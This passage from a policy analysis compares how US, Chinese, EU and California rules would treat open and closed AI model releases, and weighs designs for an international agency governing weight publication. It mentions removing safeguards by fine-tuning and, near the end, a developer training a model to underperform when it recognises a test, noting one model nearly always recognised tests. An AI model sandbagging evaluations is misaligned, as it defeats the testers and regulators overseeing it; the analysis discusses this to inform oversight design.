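Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights has a simpler commercial explanation. The company plans models of up to 10 trillion parameters, which will be expensive, and API revenue would help cover the cost. It had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed in 2025, before any of the meetings reported in 2026. Cheung and Wang suggest that the dispute between Alibaba's managers and engineers over publishing weights may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of its cloud business.

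The draft rules would have offered Alibaba an automatic licence to publish the weights, so they gave it no clear legal reason to withhold them. But the rules did not cover its API business, so a closed release required the least paperwork. Alibaba was also among the companies the ministry had called in over the summer, and outsiders don't know what officials told it. Its commercial motive was probably enough to explain the decision, but any official pressure would have been a further reason to withhold the weights.

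In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. It wants companies to build in security while they develop a model. Such standards could affect open models more than the export catalogue does, because a developer can meet them before publication.

### How settled the policy is

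Webster wrote in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict open releases, because officials already watch closely what people do online and can trace anyone who tries to reach a large audience. He thought a threat to Chinese interests from AI hacking was a more likely trigger, though it had evidently not been enough so far.

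The October draft supports him on both counts. The Commerce Ministry mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems before any other danger, and it did not mention dissent in its answers. But it proposed to ban specialised attack technology while letting developers keep publishing general models, so Beijing had not yet come to oppose open weights in general because of hacking.

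Cheung and Wang, writing the same month, thought that Beijing was converging on tiered governance, and the ministry also described its approach as tiered. Under the draft, most AI technology would stay free to export, the most advanced models would need a licence, and companies could not export the most sensitive technology at all. The middle tier is much weaker than the one Chen Bing had proposed in May. He wanted a security assessment and substantive controls for frontier technology, whereas the ministry would grant a licence on filing to developers who publish their weights. In the top tier, the ban on large models depends on what data a company trained them on, so it would not cover a very capable model trained on ordinary data.

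ChinaTalk's explanation, that the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, fits more of the draft's details. It explains why a model's popularity and training efficiency matter, and why companies can sell access through an API without restriction. But it does not explain why open-source models get a licence automatically, since a company that publishes its weights gives away much of its intellectual property. A fear of misuse does not explain this either. The most likely reason is that Chinese officials still want other countries to build on Chinese models.

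Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, expects Chinese policy to keep moving towards control. He told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets, especially as they catch up with those of American models. If he is right, the automatic licence will be hardest to defend for the strongest models, which foreign users want most. If officials started refusing it, a ministry in Nairobi could keep the Chinese models it had already downloaded, but it might be able to use later ones only through an API.

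## How current rules would treat the same model release

Four sets of rules could apply when a developer releases a large model: the US testing framework of August 2026, the Chinese export-control draft of October, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. To compare them, suppose that four developers are each about to release a model and that China has adopted its draft unchanged, which it had not done by early December 2026.

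### The four releases

Two of the models are real Chinese ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but this comparison assumes their weights are still private. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 has fewer than 2 trillion, since ChinaTalk found no Zhipu model above that size.

Outsiders have to estimate how much compute went into training them. The usual method is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and then by the number of tokens in its training data. For GLM-5, the version it released in February 2026, Zhipu gave figures of 40 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens:

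6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The comparison assumes that further training did not push GLM-5.2 past 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot disclosed too little at launch to calculate Kimi K3's training compute in the same way, but Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives an approximate upper limit.

The third model is a hypothetical American open-weight model that is as good at hacking as the best closed models. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a release is plausible because Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and others in March 2026 to build open frontier models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

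The fourth is Astra, the closed model that OpenAI submitted for the US review. The comparison assumes that training Astra took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as training xAI's Grok 4 probably did a year earlier.

| Release | US framework | Chinese draft | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open; at most about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Exempt | Licence needed because of its size, but automatic for an open release | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties if above 10²⁵ FLOP; otherwise basic duties |
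| GLM-5.2 (open; assumed below 10²⁵ FLOP) | Exempt | No licence, unless it ranks in the global top ten or another item in the draft applies | Not covered | Two basic duties |
| Invented American model (open; 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Exempt | Not covered | Covered, but free to release | Systemic-risk duties |
| Astra (closed; assumed above 10²⁶ FLOP) | Voluntary testing before release | Not covered | Covered, but free to release | Systemic-risk duties |

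### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model has had four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

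A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The release then gives anyone much of the information the documents would have contained. The weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the other two duties still apply. To offer the open model GLM-5.2 in the EU, Zhipu would have to publish a summary of its training data.

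The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not achieve any of these things, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

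The Act's preamble also acknowledges that a release can't be undone. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The preamble calls this notice especially important for planned open releases, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can later ask it to withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. OpenAI could comply by switching Astra off, while the developer of the American open model could only take down its own download page.

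Kimi K3 is the hardest of the four to classify. If training it took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot would have the same systemic-risk duties as OpenAI, despite using less than a sixth of the compute assumed for Astra. If it took 9 × 10²⁴, Moonshot's duties would depend on its custom licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept a licence as open source if, for example, it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with many users. A model that anyone can download may therefore not qualify as open source, leaving its developer with all four basic duties.

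### Why the American open model avoids testing

Astra and the invented American model are equally good at hacking, but the US framework covers only Astra. The proliferation argument would support the opposite, since OpenAI could still correct or withdraw Astra if testers missed something.

The exemption matters even though the framework is voluntary. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice. Developers of exempt models face less pressure to take part. If officials carry out the reported plan to add frontier open models to the framework, this difference would disappear.

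Closed American models can fall outside the framework too. It covers models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a phrase that Ramkumar's sources said companies and the White House could interpret differently. The sources thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models. So Astra's result in the table might not apply to another closed American model trained with as much compute.

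### The Chinese results

The Chinese draft would require a licence for Kimi K3 but probably not for GLM-5.2, which is below the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters. In this case the threshold covers the more dangerous model, since K3 did better in the British and American hacking tests. But DeepSeek's models, which attackers seem to prefer, are also below it.

GLM-5.2 could still need a licence under the top-ten test. ChinaTalk points out that ranking organisations often disagree because they use different tests and scoring methods. Zhipu's model might rank eighth on one list and fourteenth on another, and the draft does not specify which list counts.

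Some developers seem unwilling to rely on the size threshold. On 22 October, six days after the draft came out, the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, citing Reuters, reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release.

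No DeepSeek model had more than 2 trillion parameters at that time. The company may have registered a larger, unreleased model, expected a place in a top ten, or been careful. The interim rule requires only registration, not the "approval" mentioned in the headline. The episode shows that companies could complete the paperwork quickly for an open release, but it is weak evidence of how officials would handle licences under a final rule.

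The draft's licence requirements also depend on whether a developer publishes a model's weights before giving them to a foreign host. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies, according to Shivam. If Moonshot wanted Amazon to host K3 before its weights were public, it would need an ordinary licence to send them. If it first published the weights under an automatic licence, Amazon could download them like anyone else. A developer that wants foreign hosts therefore has a reason to publish, which spreads the model much further than a private deal would. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same effect.

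### What each rule depends on

China and California use the same compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, for different purposes. In California, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must disclose information, while in China the developer would need a licence to send the model's core technology abroad. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, and the US framework has no published compute threshold.

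Releasing a model openly gives its developer a full exemption in the US. In the EU, the exemption is partial and applies only if the model has no systemic risk. California's SB 53 gives developers of open models no advantage. In China, a restricted model would get its licence automatically if it were open.

Only the US framework depends on where the developer comes from. SB 53 would in principle cover a Chinese company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although California would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business there.

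The Chinese draft applies to transfers out of China. An American company with a laboratory in Beijing could need a licence to send a large model from there to the United States. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a Chinese company can be exporting a model even when it moves it to servers that it owns and runs abroad. The company could avoid exporting the weights by training the model abroad, but it would probably have to send its training code and methods there, and the draft covers those too.

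The US framework depends most directly on what a model can do, because models qualify based on National Security Agency tests. These tests cover only hacking, so a closed model poor at hacking but very good at virology could fall outside the framework. The Chinese draft has separate items for AI agents and tools that find software flaws, with minimum levels for measures such as accuracy and success rates. A general model of any size could fall under these items, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that being able to act as an agent is not enough by itself.

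The European Commission can also consider a model's abilities. It can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess what its model could do only if the model has crossed the law's compute threshold.

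### How a developer could stay under the thresholds

American officials originally chose 10²⁶ FLOP partly because of what they expected models trained with that much compute to be able to do. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* quotes a December 2024 draft of the AI Diffusion Rule, in which government experts expected such models to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. The draft mentioned weapons of mass destruction in particular.

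A forecast like this goes out of date as training methods improve. As an illustration, if the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Kimi K3 already shows the problem, since it took over a simulated company network after training with far less compute than SB 53's threshold.

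Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one. Suppose an American company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that it keeps private, uses that model to generate training data, and then trains a second model on the data with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later training of the same model, but does not mention compute used to generate data, so the company could probably publish the second model without a risk summary. The EU's rules would be harder to avoid this way. The second model's own training compute is above the EU's lower threshold, and the AI Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic data.

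None of the compute thresholds counts the computing power people use to run a model after training. A user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a task many times. An attacker who needs to get into only one company may be satisfied with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts.

A developer could also get around China's parameter threshold by publishing two models of 1.5 trillion parameters each, one for planning and one for writing code, which users could run together. The controls don't cover small versions for a user's own device, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the Commerce Ministry has not fully defined these. Compressing a large model's file may not be enough to qualify it.

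The timing of the top-ten test is a problem because the test applies at export and relies on public evaluations. A developer that published its weights on launch day might pass because nobody would have ranked the model yet. This would have helped Moonshot less with K3, because outsiders could test the online service before the weights came out.

EU rules leave a gap after a model is released. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Someone could train an open model for hacking with 1% of that compute without taking on those duties. A developer can also use its licence to forbid any use of the model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties, but the ban does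 not stop a criminal in Europe from downloading the model.

The simplest way for an American developer to avoid the US framework is to publish the weights. A developer that wants to keep its model closed could instead make it worse at hacking, as Moonshot and Tencent did. This would make the model safer if its hacking ability really fell, whereas shrinking the model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion would do little for safety.

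Developers know a model's approximate size and compute before training begins, but nobody can test its abilities until it has been at least partly trained. Regulators can therefore still use size and compute to get early notice of a model, as the EU does, and to decide which models to examine first. These measures are much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

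## Whether an international agency could regulate model release

Because published weights cross borders, a national rule on release works only if other countries with comparable models have a similar one. This is the main argument for giving an international agency some authority over release. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported creating an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

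### What existing proposals say about weights

The compute-cap paper contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that fears superhuman AI would cause human extinction, later published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and the Chinese draft. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the agency's technical staff.

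Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, many of them open. They think governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models but can prevent large changes to them. Their draft therefore bans further training of an existing model if that training takes more than 10²³ FLOP.

That limit would do little to protect safeguards. The heaviest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, far more than ordinary safeguards can survive. By the formula used earlier for GLM-5's training, the same attack on that model would take:

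6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the limit, and too little to need an inspector's approval. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so a hacker with an altered model from 2026 is not their main concern.

Their rules on chips might matter more. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Those 16 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory and Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56, so anyone running K3 quickly and uncompressed would probably have to do it under inspection. But the inspectors would mainly look for forbidden training, not check what people asked the model to do.

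Chinese and Western scientists have come closer to addressing model release through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began near Oxford in 2023. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, they said that no AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. They wanted governments to register the most advanced models and have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A power to stem distribution would naturally include stopping the publication of a model's weights, though the statement does not mention open weights.

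IDAIS lists Fu Ying, who later defended open source in Paris, and Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, among the signatories. Their signatures suggest that Chinese supporters of open models can accept limits on dangerous ones. But Zhipu's flagship model was still closed at the time, and the signatories did not have to say how a regulator would decide whether a model was dangerous.

Later IDAIS statements assigned roles to both national and international bodies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that in Venice in September 2024, the scientists said developers must show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for advanced models to be monitored after deployment, but a developer cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model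 on other people's machines.

Experts in both the United States and China have proposed restricting the release of some models' weights, rather than banning or permitting open weights in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, and asks for independent testing of any model suspected of having this capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, according to demonstrated safety and the context of use. Chen Bing presented a similar three-tier proposal at a Chinese court's roundtable.

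### Who would pay for a restriction

A restriction on publishing dangerous models would still hurt some countries much more than others. If an agency banned the release of weights above some level of ability, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their closed models. Moonshot and Zhipu would lose foreign customers who won't use a Chinese API, and China would lose some of its influence abroad.

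Free release, however, would defeat controls that closed developers had accepted. Suppose OpenAI agreed to give its strongest hacking features only to customers whose identity it had checked. If Moonshot published an equally capable model four months later, anyone OpenAI had turned away could download it. OpenAI would have lost customers, and the controls would have given only four months of protection, so it might refuse to restrict its next model.

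The line does not run neatly between the two countries, since ByteDance keeps its main models closed and Nvidia's coalition is building open ones.

An agency would find violations easier to detect than nuclear inspectors do, because a developer can't release weights to the whole world in secret, as a state can with uranium enrichment. It would probably learn of a forbidden release within hours. It could also require developers to submit a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Anyone could then check that the published weights were the ones the agency had seen. However, the agency would discover a violation only when it was too late to undo.

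### The same hazard tests for open and closed models

Under one design, the agency's members would agree on a short list of hazards, such as help with pathogens and attacks on computer networks, and set a limit for each. A developer would have to show that its model was below every limit before releasing it in any form. The list would exclude political content, so a government concerned about a model's output about Taiwan would have to test for that separately.

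The agency's members would have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. If the agency tested what a determined user could get a model to do, it would leave a closed model's filters in place but fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, so open models would fail more often. If it removed the safeguards from both, closed models could fail because of abilities that no customer could use.

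The simulated-network results show how much this choice matters. If the limit were a complete takeover in half of all attempts, a test of raw ability, with safeguards off, would have stopped the two most reliable American models of July 2026, which succeeded six and seven times out of ten. It would have allowed Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model, which succeeded once. With safeguards on, the American models might have passed too. But the developer of an open model that reached five out of ten would have no comparable way to pass.

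Testing what users can get is better because the purpose is to limit what people can do. Defenders everywhere would gain from it, but closed developers would gain the most commercially. Chinese negotiators would expect that commercial advantage and might accept only a high limit.

Any member could repeat the tests once the weights were public, but by then it would be too late to stop the release. Before release, Moonshot would have to let foreign testers fine-tune its model, probably on Moonshot's own machines so that they could not copy it. American companies would have to give Chinese testers similar access to closed models, and both governments would worry about espionage.

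A developer could cheat by training a model to do badly whenever it recognised a test. Kimi K3 could nearly always recognise one. A developer could also publish a safe model and quietly help an outside group to publish training data that would make it dangerous. The fingerprint would not reveal this.

If a non-member published a model above the limit, members' developers would argue that withholding similar models no longer protected anyone. They would often be right that releasing another such model added little risk. But if the agency raised the limit every time, the least careful country would in effect set it for everyone. The agency could instead raise the limit only for the specific hazard, and only after tests confirmed that the published model had the ability that created it.

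### A waiting period before publication

A waiting period would burden open developers less, because it would delay publication without preventing it. Suppose a developer had to submit its finished model three months before publishing the weights, but could sell access through an API in the meantime. Defenders with access to closed models now have a head start equal to the measured lag of 4 to 7 months, and the waiting period would add three months to it.

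The table applies this to the earlier example of a software company that has 100 serious flaws to repair and fixes 15 a month.

| Time an open model takes to catch up | Flaws left at publication, no wait | Flaws left at publication, three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | None; the company has just finished |
| 7 months | None; the company has just finished | None; customers have had about three months to install the last repairs |

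The wait is most valuable when open models catch up quickly. It would be much less useful for biology, where defences can take years to put in place.

Closed developers would gain by keeping their lead for longer. At the shorter lag, open models would be 7 months behind closed ones instead of 4. Moonshot would find it harder to compete, though the delay would grow with each release only if labs had to wait for each other's weights to build on them. A bank in Nairobi without access to closed models would also wait longer for a comparable model of its own. The agency could compensate by giving defenders in every member country early access to the submitted model.

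Alternatively, the agency could prohibit anyone from publishing weights until seven months after the release of the first closed model with the same ability. An open model that took seven months to catch up would not have to wait. This rule would follow marginal risk more closely, but developers would dispute which models were equally capable. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks but almost seven on the simulated network, so Zhipu would have had to wait either three more months or only days, depending on the test.

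The agency could easily check the publication date. A developer might try to start the waiting period with an unfinished model and later substitute a better one, but the fingerprints would not match. A leak like that of Meta's LLaMA would be harder to deal with, because a developer tired of waiting could arrange one and blame a partner. Members could reduce the temptation by fining developers for any leak during the wait, whatever the cause.

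If a non-member published an equally capable model one month into a member's three-month wait, the remaining two months would protect almost nobody, so the agency should end the wait. Members might leave if this kept happening. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits training compute, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. It is still longer than the three-month wait, so a member could not publish a finished model sooner by withdrawing.

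### Notification only

Members could agree only to notify the agency before a developer published weights. This would resemble existing practice, since companies already have to notify the European Commission about the largest models and register some exports with the Chinese Commerce Ministry. A developer might submit a description of the model and its test results 30 days before publication. The agency would pass these to members but could not delay the release.

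The release of Kimi K3 shows how much more warning defenders could get. The British and American testers reported a week after the model went online, four days before its weights came out. With 30 days' notice and equally quick testing, network operators would have had 23 days' warning instead of four.

Countries with no testing body of their own would benefit most. Open developers would lose little except secrecy about their plans, but that secrecy matters to a Chinese company if American officials might use notice of a release to prepare sanctions. The agency would need to restrict who could see the commercial details.

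A developer would have little reason to avoid giving notice if doing so couldn't lead to a refusal. The developer might describe the model vaguely or understate its abilities, but any member could test the published weights and compare the results with the notice. If a non-member published without warning, members would lose nothing by continuing to notify each other.

This makes notification the most stable of the five designs, but also the weakest. If a developer announced a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, the agency would have 30 days to ask the developer's government to stop the release.

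### Restraint in exchange for guaranteed access

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the NPT, which they note has 191 parties.

In an AI version, no member would publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, and the countries that had such models would guarantee the others access. Kenya, for example, would give up the chance to download the most powerful models, but its ministries would have a right to use them.

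The guarantee would have to hold even during a dispute with the supplier. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a US government promise of API access would not reassure many ministries. A stronger guarantee would put copies of the weights in secure data centres in several countries, under the agency's control. But the US government would then have to let the country's best closed models go abroad, and storing the weights at more sites would increase the risk of theft.

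Under this bargain, China's companies would lose some of the goodwill that free models bring, but Beijing could become a guaranteed supplier. It has already promised members of WAICO, its new AI organisation, easier terms for some exports.

Access would also be worth less than it is under the NPT, because a country could stay outside the agreement, accept no inspections, and still download a model only 4 to 7 months behind the best. Guaranteed access would become more valuable only if nearly all leading developers stopped publishing their models. Scher and colleagues use chips as a stronger inducement, with sales normally approved for members and refused to everyone else.

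The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Seals work on uranium, but an AI agency couldn't use them to control a model file that anyone can copy. It could more easily check whether suppliers were providing the access they had promised. For example, it could regularly run the same tests on a supplier's service to see whether the supplier had substituted a weaker model.

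A supplier could cheat by slowing the service or suspending it on national security grounds, and a recipient could cheat by distilling the model and publishing the result. Guaranteed access would make distillation easier, so the agency would need to watch for suspicious use, much as developers of closed models do now.

Non-members are a greater threat to this bargain than to the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then acquired them, though according to Finke the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty survived, partly because a country that builds a bomb does not give other countries one. But if a country publishes a dangerous model, anyone can download it, including criminals in member countries.

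The bargain would therefore need to include every country able to train such a model. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The lag may be shorter for open models. In December 2025, France's Mistral was close to the best Chinese open models in users' votes, although such votes do not measure dangerous abilities.

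### Common tests with national decisions

The last design would leave all release decisions to national governments and have them share only testing methods. Britain and the United States did something like this when they tested Kimi K3 together, but they are allies. In December 2024, experts from several countries attended a workshop at Peking University. Their statement, published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), called for tests of open models that could be trusted "even between countries with strained relationships" and asked researchers to concentrate on marginal risk. Castro (2024) argued in *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* that countries competing to lead in AI need not compete over the foundations of AI safety.

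The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a possible partner for this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s.

Both governments would gain information without giving up any power. Smaller countries could use the test results to decide what to install. Open models would be easier to check than closed ones, because any member could download the weights and repeat a test, whereas testing a closed model would require its developer's cooperation.

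A government could still cheat by sharing only flattering results or withholding its best tests. The US government classifies the hacking tests used to decide which models its framework covers, and it would be reluctant to show them to a country whose hackers attack American companies. A good biology test can also be dangerous to share, because an attacker may learn from its questions what to ask. Members could begin by sharing scoring methods, ways of removing safeguards, and questions that are no longer sensitive.

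When a non-member published a model, a shared test could help members agree quickly on what it could do, though not on how to respond. Washington and Beijing might both find that a model could take over a small company's network, and one might still permit its release while the other refused. The test would at least show them that they disagreed about how much risk to accept rather than about what the model could do.

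### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry still called the talks an AI dialogue, and quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion. It is also unclear whether a government could use the channel to object to the publication of a dangerous model.

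Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the design in which countries use common tests but make their own decisions. Bessent did not distinguish between open and closed models. Taken literally, he was offering to discuss pre-release tests with Beijing even though Washington's framework, as presented in August, did not include such tests for American open models.

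On 19 November, before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also reports that he said AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that it was "past time" for international frameworks.

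The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The dialogue appears to have produced no joint tests or rules on publishing weights by early December.

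In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) points out that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before release.

The G20, a forum of large economies, is unlikely to create an agency either. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and planned to press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada intended to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes deregulation as a central theme of the American agenda. The leaders' summit was due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*), so it had produced no results as of early December. Trump and Xi were expected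 to meet there again.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Since Trump rejects international regulation and his officials oppose new bodies, an agency with power over releases seems out of reach for now. But governments could use the existing dialogue to share test methods or notify each other of releases.

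Distrust is harder to overcome. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and notes that developers release it with open weights. An American official who agreed might use an agency to block Chinese models regardless of their test results, and Chinese officials might suspect this. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi presented WAICO in 2025 as a body that could set rules for AI, while the United States rejected regulation through international bodies. So the two governments already disagree about which institutions should exist.

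Sceptics also doubt that Chinese and US officials mean the same thing by control of AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor suggests that the Communist Party may be adopting a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement. The contributor is also unsure whether possible limits on Chinese open models come from fear of uncontrolled AI or from rivalry over technology.

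There is some evidence that Washington and Beijing share concerns about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi publicly agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also quotes TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, which wrote in September 2026 that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend" of improving itself. MIRI has a reason to look for such signs, because its proposed treaty depends on China, and neither statement commits Beijing to withholding a model. But the two governments could use the same test even if their motives differ. Each could want to know whether a model can attack a power grid because it fears for its own grid.

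A further objection is that a great power could break its promise. Finke assumes that countries would have no technical means of stopping each other's AI development, so the main penalty would be damage to a violator's reputation. That may be too weak to make a government give up a large military or commercial advantage. It is more likely to be enough to make a government accept a three-month delay or give notice, because it would give up less by complying.

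Defenders of a stronger agency can point out that governments once accepted inspections that had seemed equally unlikely. Finke attributes this to their belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. No AI incident has yet frightened the US and Chinese governments that much. They will be able to respond to such an incident much faster if their testers already agree on how to measure what a model can do.
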